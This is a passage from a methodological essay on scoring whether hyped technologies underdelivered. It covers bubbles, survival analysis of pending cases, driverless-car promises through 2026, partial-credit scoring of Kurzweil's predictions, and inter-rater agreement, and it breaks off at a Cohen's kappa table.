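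Goldfarb and Kirsch use their framework to rank technologies from 0 to 8 by how likely each was to produce a bubble, and compare the ranking with what happened. They also discuss technologies that, by their theory, should have produced bubbles but did not. After fixing the framework, they tried it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. This is good practice because rules nearly always fit the cases they were based on.

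Goldfarb and Kirsch's best decision was to look for technologies without bubbles as well as those with them, which gave them a denominator that most lists of failed technologies lack. They could find no earlier study that systematically compared speculative episodes with occasions when speculation might have broken out but did not.

But the 58 innovations can't be used to calculate a failure rate for hyped technologies. They came from research on long waves in the economy, which had already identified them as major innovations. A heavily promoted invention that came to nothing would not have qualified. If promoters had hyped 100 inventions and 25 had become major, a study of those 25 would miss the 75 failures. The sample also includes innovations that got little publicity, which don't belong in the denominator of that rate.

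*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and Armstrong, 2018) has the same limitation. It tests for bubbles in the share prices of companies that commercialised 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000. It defines a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline, which Goldfarb and Kirsch would call a boom and bust. Anyone combining the two datasets would have to recode one of them.

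### Bubbles and underdelivery

A bubble also differs from underdelivery. Radio became part of ordinary life, but people who bought shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company, at their peak did terribly. A share cost $43 in January 1926. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that it peaked at $568 in September 1929 and cost $15 in 1932. Allowing for dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television.

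Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation around insulin, although it had dramatic effects on children's health. A technology can also disappoint without causing a crash. Large electronics companies made most 3D televisions and sold many other products, so the failure of 3D would have been hard to detect in their share prices.

Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* gives a reason to expect busts even among technologies that succeed. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While only a few companies use it, investors can protect themselves by holding other shares. As adoption across the whole economy becomes more likely, the risk spreads to nearly everything they could own. They want a higher return for bearing it, so they pay less for shares, and prices fall after the early rise. A coder who treated every such fall as underdelivery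 would count some widely adopted technologies as failures. In the model, these apparent bubbles can be identified only afterwards. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that rational models do not explain why novices make booms more likely.

However, a crash can cause a technology to underdeliver. After the London bubble, gas companies helped persuade Parliament to pass a law that slowed the adoption of electric lighting. Paris and New York had electric light while London went without it well into the 1890s. A coder scoring the same promise for London and New York in 1890 would record a failure for London but might record a success for New York.

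The recent fall in AI shares also needs careful interpretation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported a 4.4% drop in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Two weeks later, Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, reported a further one-day fall of 3.7%. They attributed the weakness partly to the election results and partly to worries that AI companies' valuations and spending were unjustified. Limits on data centres could slow AI down, but a vote for them is not evidence that the technology has failed to do what its developers promised.

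The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI shares were probably in a bubble and also calls AI "a remarkable technology". In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) argues that even if AI raises profits across the economy, today's leading AI companies may not earn them, because cheaper competitors offer most of the same performance. In the conversation *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein also called AI "probably a bubble" and a likely, perhaps transformational, boost to productivity.

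Share prices are the right measure of whether a promise to investors was kept. For any other promise, a coder should record a crash in share prices separately from whether the promise was kept. The coder should also record AI's score on Goldfarb and Kirsch's scale separately, because a high score would mean that AI has the features they associate with bubbles but wouldn't show whether AI will do what people have promised.

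### Does heavier promotion predict worse delivery?

People who cite failed technologies often assume that more heavily promoted technologies turn out worse. We can use a list of technologies to test this only if it records how heavily each one was promoted, because labeling every entry "hyped" leaves no differences in promotion to compare with the results.

Suppose a coder ranks 60 technologies by their share of press coverage and divides them into three equal groups.

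| Promotion | Technologies | Underdelivered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest third | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Middle third | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Heaviest third | 20 | 14 | 70% |

If the coder had recorded only whether each technology was hyped, and had counted the middle and top thirds as hyped, the failure rate for hyped technologies would be 24/40, or 60%. That rate would be too low for a new technology with very heavy promotion and too high for one that barely qualified as hyped. Recording the amount of promotion also lets other people choose a different cutoff and recalculate the rate.

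These invented figures would still be weak evidence. If promotion were unrelated to delivery, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the least and most promoted groups about 11% of the time. Heavily promoted technologies may also fail more often simply because people promised more, so the coder should compare technologies whose promises were about equally ambitious.

Promotion may help a technology succeed. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that investors normally spend too little on innovation because much of the benefit goes to other people, and that manias may partly make up for this, even though the last investors to join do badly. *Modeling Hype* describes a computer model in which media attention raises expectations, and adoption affects how much money goes back into improving the technology. In preliminary simulations, expectations ran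 ahead of performance, and adoption slowed after people were disappointed, then recovered as the technology improved. The model shows that these feedbacks could produce a hype cycle, but the paper's abstract calls the evidence that such cycles really happen "mixed".

A forecaster needs to know only whether promotion predicts failure, not whether it causes it. But a trend among past technologies is a poor guide to a case far outside their range, and AI may be such a case. Krugman says AI-related companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500 just before the recent fall. The closest comparison may be the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, which ruined many investors but left Britain with the railways. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe it as several times larger than the dot-com bubble, relative to the British economy of the time.

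## How long to wait before calling a technology a failure

After choosing a technology's promise and measuring its promotion, a coder still has to decide when to judge whether the technology failed. The coder can judge each technology at the deadline in its promise, give every technology the same number of years, or judge them all as they stand on the day the list is made. People who compile casual lists nearly always use the date of the list, usually without saying so.

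Suppose a company promised in 2006 that a fifth of households would own its product by 2011, and ownership reached that level in 2019. The product missed the company's deadline and would also miss a fixed window of ten years from the promise, but it would meet one of fifteen. If products are instead judged by their status when the list is compiled, a critic would record a failure in 2018 but a success in 2020.

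Judging a technology by its promised deadline is right for someone who wants to know whether to believe promoters' dates. But this test penalizes optimistic promoters. A product promised in two years that arrives in four counts as a failure, while one promised in ten that arrives in nine counts as a success. Many promises also have no deadline.

A fixed window treats technologies equally, but the coder has to decide when it starts. In 2015, Musk called self-driving almost solved. According to Deccan Chronicle, Tesla began offering a feature described as "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, and in April 2019 Musk predicted driverless taxis for the following year. Ten-year windows starting on those dates close in 2025, 2026 and 2029. The simplest rule is to start the window on the date of the promise being scored and not restart it when the promoter repeats the promise.

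The date the list is compiled is the easiest cutoff to use, but it is also the hardest to defend because it gives older technologies more time to deliver than newer ones.

### Cases that have not had their full time

A technology is a censored case if it has not delivered and the coder has not yet followed it for the full window. The term comes from medical statistics. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it with cancer studies in which some patients are still alive when the research ends. The researchers don't know how long those patients will live, but they do know that the patients survived at least until the study ended, and discarding that information would be wasteful.

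The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to keep a technology that has not yet delivered in the analysis. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes that researchers outside medicine also use the method to study how long events take to happen. For this reference class, the event is delivery.

Suppose companies promoted ten technologies in 2006 and ten more in 2016. Three in each group delivered within ten years, and two more from the 2006 group delivered in the ten years after that. At the end of 2026, a coder could report any of three figures for the share that had not delivered.

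Within a fixed window of ten years, 6 of the 20 technologies delivered and 14 did not, a failure rate of 70%. That rate counts two technologies that delivered later as failures.

On the day of the list, 12 of the 20 technologies, or 60%, had not delivered. This figure mixes technologies that have had twenty years with technologies that have had ten. Splitting it by group is more misleading, because 50% of the 2006 group and 70% of the 2016 group had not delivered. A reader might conclude that newer technologies fail more often, although the two groups had identical records after ten years.

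The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of technologies still undelivered after twenty years. The coder works out the share that go ten years without delivering and, of those, the share that go another ten, then multiplies the two.

| Years since promotion | Undelivered at the start and followed through the period | Delivered in the period | Share that stayed undelivered | Undelivered since promotion |
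|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 20 | 6 | 14/20 = 70% | 70% |
| 10 to 20 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 = 71% | 14/20 × 5/7 = 50% |

The seven undelivered technologies from 2016 count in the first row because the coder has observed their first ten years. They then drop out because their second ten years have not yet passed. For each period, the coder multiplies the running share by (1 − d/n), where n is the number of technologies still undelivered and under observation, and d is the number of those that deliver during the period. With exact dates, the coder would repeat this step at every delivery and get the same 50%.

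The 2006 group alone would also have given 50%, since 5 of its 10 technologies never delivered. The method changes the estimate when the groups' early records differ. If five of the 2016 group had delivered within ten years, the first row would fall to 12/20, or 60%, and the twenty-year estimate to 43%, while the 2006 group alone would still give 50%.

All this assumes that later technologies will behave like earlier ones. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* states the same condition for patients, whose chances of survival must not depend on when they joined the study. In the example, the coder assumes that two of the seven unfinished technologies from 2016 will deliver by 2036, because two of the seven from 2006 delivered at the same age. If none of the seven from 2016 deliver, the final figure will be 60%, and if all of them do, it will be 25%. The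 second row also rests on only seven cases. A standard 95% confidence interval around the 50% runs from about 23% to 77%, so the estimate is imprecise.

Abandoned technologies should stay in the calculation as undelivered, rather than being censored when the coder stops following them. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard methods work only if censoring carries no information about what would have happened next, and companies tend to abandon the technologies that are going badly. Suppose that companies gave up on three of the 2006 group in year 12, before the two late deliveries. If the coder censors those three, only four technologies are left, two of them deliver, and the estimated share still undelivered drops from 50% to 35%, which makes the record look better.

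### Driverless cars in 2021 and 2026

Executives made an unusual number of dated predictions about driverless cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), reproduces twenty that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's reckoning none had come true, even late.

Reporters at the same event in April 2019 gave different accounts of what Musk promised. Deccan Chronicle recorded a prediction of robotaxis (taxis with no driver) in some US markets in 2020. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reported that he expected more than a million of them on the road in 2020. Fortune (2019) described a million cars that would have the technology by mid-2020, ready for Tesla to switch on later that year.

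Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020 and began supervised rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. In August 2026, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) was still cautious about whether the supervisors had gone. By November, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, listed seven cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla offered rides with no safety monitor in the car. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars in early December 2026, or about one for every 770 that Musk had promised for 2020.

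The promise of robotaxis in some US markets came true about six years late, and the promise of a million robotaxis is still far from coming true. The table shows how a coder would score the more modest promise under each clock, at the end of 2021 and now.

| Clock | Verdict at the end of 2021 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the promise (end of 2020) | Failed | Failed |
| Five years from the promise (April 2024) | Pending | Failed |
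| Ten years from the promise (April 2029) | Pending | Delivered |
| Date of the list | Failed | Delivered |

Only the deadline leads to the same conclusion both times. In 2026, a coder using the five-year window and a coder using the date of the list reach opposite conclusions about the same seven cities.

The wider field has changed even more. At the end of 2021, no company ran a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. Brooks credits Cruise with the first, in San Francisco. By late October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities (Joshua Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Figures from California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier, but only about 8% above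 the weekly rate in April.

Someone who compiled a list of failed technologies in 2021 could reasonably have included driverless taxis, and that choice would still have seemed safe in January 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" by the authorities' decision to order robotaxis off the streets, a verdict that held for less than three years.

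Brooks objects to counting any of this as delivery. In 2018 people took "self-driving" to mean that no human would help the car, even remotely, and Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they are stuck. Brooks wrote in January that companies did not publish how often this happened, but that people believed it was every few miles. The California figures suggest it is rarer. They include 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September, which is about 4 for every 100 rides, or about one every 200 miles. Staff may also advise cars that have not stopped. A coder who requires a car to drive without any human help would still mark the promise as undelivered.

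Investors have yet to see a profit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### How long delivery usually takes

If most successful technologies deliver within five years, a five-year window will misclassify few of them as failures. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how long technologies take to deliver, because researchers can trace a discovery through the papers that cite it.

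*Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) followed biomedical papers published in 1995 for twenty years and checked whether any clinical trial or treatment guideline had cited them. Of the papers about human subjects, 30.4% had been cited this way, compared with 14.1% of the papers on fundamental biology, which also took longer to be cited. A citation in a trial is only an early step toward a treatment that doctors use, so these figures understate the wait for one.

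Some important discoveries take much longer. Hutchins and colleagues also looked up the papers behind recent Nobel Prizes in medicine. Four papers from 1984 on the body's daily rhythms led to the 2017 prize, but no clinical trial or guideline had yet cited any of them. A coder who looked for clinical use within twenty years would have recorded all four as failures.

Twenty years is a reasonable minimum to wait when the promise is that a laboratory discovery will lead to a treatment. A follow-up of 101 medical promises allowed about that long. Ten years is easier to justify when the treatment is already in trials. Medicine is slow partly because regulators require trials, so these waits would be generous for a television or a phone. Makers of those products usually expect to sell them within a year or two of announcing them.

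The wait for driverless cars should be closer to the wait for medicine than for televisions. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles without human control on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million. By August 2026 the total was above 200 million. A ten-year wait that started when the project began would have ended just as the project was speeding up.

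The coder should also say whether the event is first use or wide use, because years can separate them. Even the date of first use can be debatable. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a car from 14 October, but the company had carried selected riders there since earlier in the year.

No single window suits all of these cases. A coder who has dates for each technology can report the share that had not delivered after five, ten and twenty years, and readers can use whichever figure they need. Long windows exclude recent cases, however. MIT Technology Review's 2001 list of emerging technologies is old enough to judge at twenty years, but a list from 2016 will not be until 2036.

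### The "not yet" defence

People who distrust technology companies have a good reason to want short windows. If the window has no limit, promoters can answer every criticism by saying that the product is on its way, and the coder can never count the promise as a failure. Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020* quotes the only criticism of Tesla's earlier promises that Musk accepted in 2019, which was that "sometimes they're not on time". The million robotaxis are now a target in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025.

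A technology can also arrive too late to be useful. *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) describes how television makers tried to slim down the cathode ray tube, the bulky glass tube that produced the picture in older sets. It estimates that one large manufacturer spent about a billion euros on this. By the time the thin tubes were ready for mass production, LCD screens had improved so much that the tubes were out of date. Coders therefore need to ask whether anybody still needed a technology when it arrived. If they asked only whether it arrived, they would record the thin tube as a success.

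Short windows cause the opposite error, counting slow successes as failures. This error is largest for technologies that need new infrastructure, safety testing or changes in the law, and these often have the largest effects.

When a technology has not delivered, its promoters may say "not yet". The coder can use a good list of past cases to estimate how often they are right. In the worked example, seven technologies from 2006 had not delivered after ten years, and two of them (about 29%) delivered in the next ten. With real data, the coder could also check whether that chance shrinks as technologies get older. If few deliver after year fifteen, there is little reason to accept "not yet" in year twenty.

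How long to wait also depends on the forecast. Someone assessing a promise that AI will do something by 2028 needs to know how often earlier promises came true within about two years. The share that eventually came true can't be used instead, because half the technologies in a set could deliver within twenty years even if only one in twenty did so within two.

### Can anyone test Amara's law?

Defenders of delayed technologies often cite Amara's law, which holds that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Its originator, Roy Amara, led the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation.

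The law is close to untestable as stated, because it does not say how long the short run lasts or how to measure an effect. A believer can say that the short run is not over when a technology disappoints and that the long run has arrived when it succeeds. The usual examples are technologies that eventually became important, such as the internet, and leave out those that did not, such as jetpacks.

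A narrower version of the law could be tested using forecasts made at the same time for the same technology, some for five years ahead and some for twenty. Suppose forecasters in 2006 expected a product to be in 20% of homes by 2011 and 40% by 2026. If the true figures were 5% and 70%, the case would fit the law. It would count against the law if they were 5% and 30%, because the forecasters would have been too optimistic both times. The researcher would have to repeat this for a full set of technologies, including the forgotten ones. The long forecasts would be hard to find, since promoters seldom publish household figures for twenty years ahead.

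Brooks is one of the few people who have published such forecasts and tracked their accuracy. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalls making them in 2018 because of the "immense amount of hype" about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and dating them as far ahead as 2050. Brooks gave 2027 as the earliest year in which electric cars could reach 30% of US car sales, and now calls that far too optimistic, because the share was 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024. Brooks also gave 2032 as the earliest year for a driverless taxi that could pick people up anywhere in part of a major city, but concedes that Waymo had something that looked and felt like one eight years sooner. The two forecasts were for nine and fourteen years ahead and missed in opposite directions. This is hardly a test of the law, but it suggests that the point at which forecasts become too pessimistic,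 if there is one, varies between technologies.

Even if the law proved true on average, a coder could not use it to predict which late technologies will recover, so it is not a reason to change a "failed" to a "pending".

### Reporting four outcomes

Much of this dispute goes away if the coder reports four outcomes (on time, late, pending and abandoned) instead of classifying every case as "delivered" or "failed". "Pending" means that the promise is unmet but someone is still working on it. The coder should note which pending promises are overdue, to distinguish them from those whose deadlines have not yet passed.

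| Promise | Deadline | Outcome in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | On time |
| Tesla: robotaxis in some US markets | 2020 | Late |
| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Pending, overdue |
| Waymo: commercial service in London | September 2026 | Pending, overdue |
| Waymo: more than 20 additional cities | End of 2026 | Pending |

The London entry could soon change. In *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, Popa (2026) reported in mid-September that Waymo did not yet have a permit for the service it had scheduled for that month. At the end of October, the company had still not expanded overseas. Waymo set its target of more than 20 additional cities in February, when it served six metropolitan areas. It served 15 US cities at the end of October and looked likely to miss the target, but it had two months left.

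"Abandoned" needs its own rule, or coders will use it for anything they think is hopeless. Brooks treated the hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, as a closed case when the last hyperloop company went out of business. Other people can check that rule, but it applies to a whole technology, and one company's promise can be abandoned much earlier. General Motors shut down Cruise in December 2024, so Cruise's own promises count as abandoned even though driverless taxis were spreading.

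Readers can calculate whichever failure rate they want from the four counts. Suppose that of the twenty technologies in the worked example, four delivered on time, four delivered late, nine are pending and three were abandoned in year 12. If anything other than delivery on time is a failure, the failure rate is 16/20, or 80%. If late delivery is acceptable, it is 12/20, or 60%. If only abandonment counts as failure, it is 3/20, or 15%, though a coder who leaves out the pending cases will get 3/11, or 27%. A writer who quoted only one of these rates could make it look as if the same twenty technologies had mostly failed or mostly succeeded.

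## Scoring partial success

Some technologies arrive on time but do only part of what their promoters promised. To score one, a coder has to choose how to measure delivery, what to compare the result with, and how to convert partial success into a number.

### Yardsticks and comparisons

Coders can measure delivery in at least four ways.

| Yardstick | What the coder checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
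| Technical function | Whether the technology does what its makers described | A single prototype may be enough to pass |
| Adoption | How many of the intended users have it | Sales figures include products that buyers soon stopped using |
| Revenue | How much customers pay for it | Revenue can fall because the technology has become cheap |
| Social or economic effect | Changes in health, output, travel time and so on | Other causes may explain the change |

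The coder can compare a technology's results with what was promised or with what people had before. Only the first comparison can establish underdelivery. But people who say that a technology "worked" often mean that it improved on what they had before, which can be true even if it fell short of the promise.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. According to his *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), nobody was selling one as late as June 2009, but by December several smartphone apps offered translation. One of them, Jibbigo, later became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. The apps were a success compared with what travellers had before, but a failure compared with the prediction, because they had been on sale for only a few months and were hardly in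 common use.

The yardsticks give different results here too. Jibbigo did well in the download charts, which is a sign of adoption. But the software engineer Dan Luu (2022), who has graded the predictions of several futurists, describes the translation technology of 2010 as "basically hopeless", which would make it a failure of technical function.

### Revenue and the dot-com benchmark

Revenue is the easiest measure to apply across technologies because every result is in dollars. The technology consultant Jeffrey Funk used it in the OpenMind comparison mentioned earlier, between video streaming ($70 billion) and the e-commerce of the dot-com era ($446 billion).

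The comparison is hard to fudge because enthusiasm for a technology does not change its sales. It works less well as a test of underdelivery because it does not account for what anybody promised. If an analyst had forecast streaming revenue of $50 billion, the actual $70 billion would have beaten the forecast by 40% and still fallen 84% short of e-commerce. The benchmark is also a successful technology. Many internet businesses of the 1990s earned very little, so a new technology could do better than most of them and still fail Funk's test.

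Revenue also does not show how much a technology added. E-commerce revenue includes the price of books and televisions that people would otherwise have bought in shops, and streaming has partly replaced cable subscriptions and DVDs. Falling prices can also reduce revenue while use grows. If the price of a service drops by 90% and the number of customers grows fivefold, revenue halves.

Funk's benchmark is the right one when promoters said their technology would be as big as the internet, as AI promoters sometimes say, because the dot-com figure is then part of what they promised. The coder would still have to give the new technology as many years as e-commerce had.

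### Turning "partly" into a number

Binary scoring allows two verdicts, delivered and underdelivered. Ordinal scoring ranks outcomes, for example as "met", "mostly met", "mostly unmet" and "unmet", without specifying how far apart they are. Fractional scoring gives each case a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose that a list contains ten technologies. Three did everything their promoters promised, three failed completely and four were partial successes.

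| Credit for each partial success | Total credit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 70% |

In general,

failure rate = 1 − (S + wP) / N

where S is the number of full successes, P the number of partial successes, N the total and w the credit for a partial success. Moving w from 0 to 1 changes the failure rate by P/N, which is 40 percentage points here. A coder who publishes S, P and N lets readers choose their own w.

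The 50% in the middle row is the average shortfall, not the chance that a technology fails. Only three of the ten technologies failed outright.

Half credit is also a rough guess, but the coder can calculate the credit when the promise was a number. If a company promised that 20% of households would own a product and 15% did, the company met 75% of its promise. Suppose the four partial successes met 90%, 60%, 30% and 20% of their promises. Their credit adds up to 2, so the failure rate is again 50%. A coder who wants yes-or-no verdicts needs a cutoff. The failure rate is 60% if a success must meet at least 80% of the promise, and 40% if it must meet at least 25%.

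Fractional scores need a cap of 1. Otherwise, one technology that sold five times as much as promised would cancel out four complete failures.

Averaging ordinal scores causes problems. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a study in which Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The experts used a scale of 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

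"Bingo" and "Okay" both meant that the forecast had come true, and differed only in how remarkable the forecast was. Muehlhauser points out that averaging ordinal ratings is technically inappropriate, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. Averaging could easily change the verdict on an individual forecast, though. If five experts chose 2 and three chose 3, the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail, although most of the panel thought it had come true. A forecast could also pass with an average of 2 when four experts chose 1 and the other four chose 3, meaning that half the panel thought it had not happened yet.

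Some people leave out partial successes. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, does this when using the research group Arb's verdicts on predictions by three science fiction writers. For Isaac Asimov, Arb found 23 correct predictions, 29 incorrect and 14 that were ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky ignores the 14 and reports that 44% were correct. The figure would be 35% if they counted as wrong and 56% if they counted as right. Of Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, 11 were correct, 4 were incorrect and 8 were in between. Karnofsky reports 73% for these, but counting the 8 as wrong would give 48% and counting them as right would give 83%.

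Luu would count a near miss as a miss and drop only the ambiguous predictions. This distinction is reasonable because a near miss can be clearly judged wrong, even if people may not like that verdict, while an ambiguous prediction can't be clearly judged. Arb put both in the same column, so readers of Karnofsky's tables can't tell them apart. Coders should record near misses and ambiguous predictions in separate columns.

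### How Kurzweil's predictions scored 86% and 7%

Kurzweil's predictions are a good test of how much these rules matter, because several people have scored them and reached wildly different results.

Kurzweil's own essay lists 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It rates 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. Even with these generous ratings, the failure rate is 22% if anything short of entirely correct counts as a failure, but it is 2% if only the wrong predictions count.

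Most of the predictions that Kurzweil rates "essentially correct" came true a little late. He argues that a few years should not matter, since the book made its predictions by decade and critics had said that they would take many decades or never come true. If a computer passed the Turing test, by being mistaken for a human, in 2033 rather than in 2029 as predicted, Kurzweil would lose a $20,000 bet on the date but would still claim to have been right about the future.

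IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces another of Kurzweil's self-assessments, in which he divided the same book into 108 predictions. He rated 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted a more independent score, so he asked for volunteers on the forum Less Wrong and on Reddit. Nine people rated 172 statements about 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said that they could not decide (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). One person rated every statement and another rated only ten. Of the 531 ratings, 27% were "true", 15% were "weakly true", and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, on the website Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of ratings true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These volunteers could choose which statements to rate, so their result is less reliable.

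Armstrong wrote the rules beforehand and published them in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Predictions for 2009 had until 2011 to come true. He told raters not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt or penalize predictions for being obvious. They also had to consider whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. 34 people took part, and 24 of them rated every statement. About 12% of the ratings were "true" and another 12% were "weakly true". Karnofsky notes that 52% were "false".

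Luu's score of 7% and Kurzweil's 86% are for different lists of predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had repeated the 86% claim and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded that list as it stood at the time. It paraphrases predictions from more than one book, and most of its entries are about 2019. Luu found 4 of 59 correct. Including a few doubtful entries would raise the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

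| Scorer | Predictions | What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 for 2009 | True only | 27% |
| Armstrong's second group | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
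| Armstrong's second group | 105 for 2019 | True only | 12% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | Correct as written | 7% |

(Armstrong's figures are shares of all ratings, and the others are shares of predictions.)

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for his 2009 predictions and Armstrong's. Kurzweil's score would still be 78% without the 12 late predictions he counted as "essentially correct", and Armstrong's first group of assessors rated only 42% correct even when they allowed two extra years.

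Most of the difference between those two figures probably comes from how the graders read ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones and iPods in their pockets, and illustrated it with a jacket that had 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that computers with sharp displays would range in size from rings and pins to credit cards and thin books, and he called this essentially correct. Luu, grading Wikipedia's shorter version of the prediction, marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers were in use.

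Kurzweil and Luu also differ over whether a technology only has to exist for a prediction about it to count as correct. Kurzweil defends his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by saying that he did not predict they would be common. Luu rejects a similar prediction about displays in glasses because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so if existence were enough, the prediction would have been true when Kurzweil made it.

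Partial credit and prediction dates explain most of the remaining difference between the scores, though Kurzweil is still the outlier. Armstrong's 42% falls to 27% if only predictions graded "true" count, and the equivalent figure for 2019 predictions is 12%. Luu gave no partial credit and mostly graded predictions for 2019, so Luu's 7% is not far from the 12% that Armstrong's volunteers found.

Splitting predictions differently can also change the score. One of Armstrong's raters pointed to a passage in which Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The rater marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one out of two for a passage that would have scored zero as a single prediction.

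### Objections to Luu's grading

Luu marks a prediction joined by "and" as wrong if any part of it fails. Kurzweil predicted that neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural nets were, but genetic algorithms were not, so Luu marked the prediction wrong. This is logically correct, but neural nets were by far the more important half. A fractional score would have given the prediction 0.5.

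The grading is also inconsistent about whether to follow the wording or the spirit of a prediction. Luu accepts that people could give spoken commands to computers in 2009, while saying that the answer would be "no" in spirit. But Luu marks as wrong the prediction that computers would make their own art and music by 2019 because, although "maybe arguably technically true", it was not close in spirit. Either rule would have been defensible if Luu had applied it throughout.

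Luu was also the only grader and did not research a few entries, reasoning that they could hardly affect such a low score. That is true of the total, which was 11%, but skipping entries would be bad practice in a list where the result was close.

Luu has a good criticism of Armstrong's second assessment in return, which is that adding up all the ratings does not show what share of the predictions came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But this standard is very strict. If 29 of the 34 raters chose "true" and the other five chose "false", the average would not round to "true". If each prediction instead gets its most common rating, 14 of the 105 are true (after removing nine raters who skipped many statements). The same ratings give 3%, 12% or 13%, depending on how the coder combines them.

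None of these scores accounts for how hard the predictions were. Luu complains that Kurzweil's successes were mostly dull, such as predicting that the world economy would not collapse. Arb dealt with this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. In Karnofsky's tables, the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein was right in 19 of 60 clear cases, or 32%, but in only 1 of the 17 difficult ones. Asimov did about as well on the difficult predictions as on the rest. Coders of technologies could similarly record how ambitious each promise was, so that a company does not look reliable merely because it promised little.

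### Measuring agreement between coders

Inter-rater agreement shows how much a failure rate depends on who did the scoring. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two coders reach the same verdict. But two people who guessed at random would agree quite often, especially if both nearly always guessed "underdelivered". Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

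κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ana and Ben separately score the same 40 technologies, a kappa of 1 means they agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| | Ben: underdelivered | Ben: delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: underdelivered | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Ana: delivered | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

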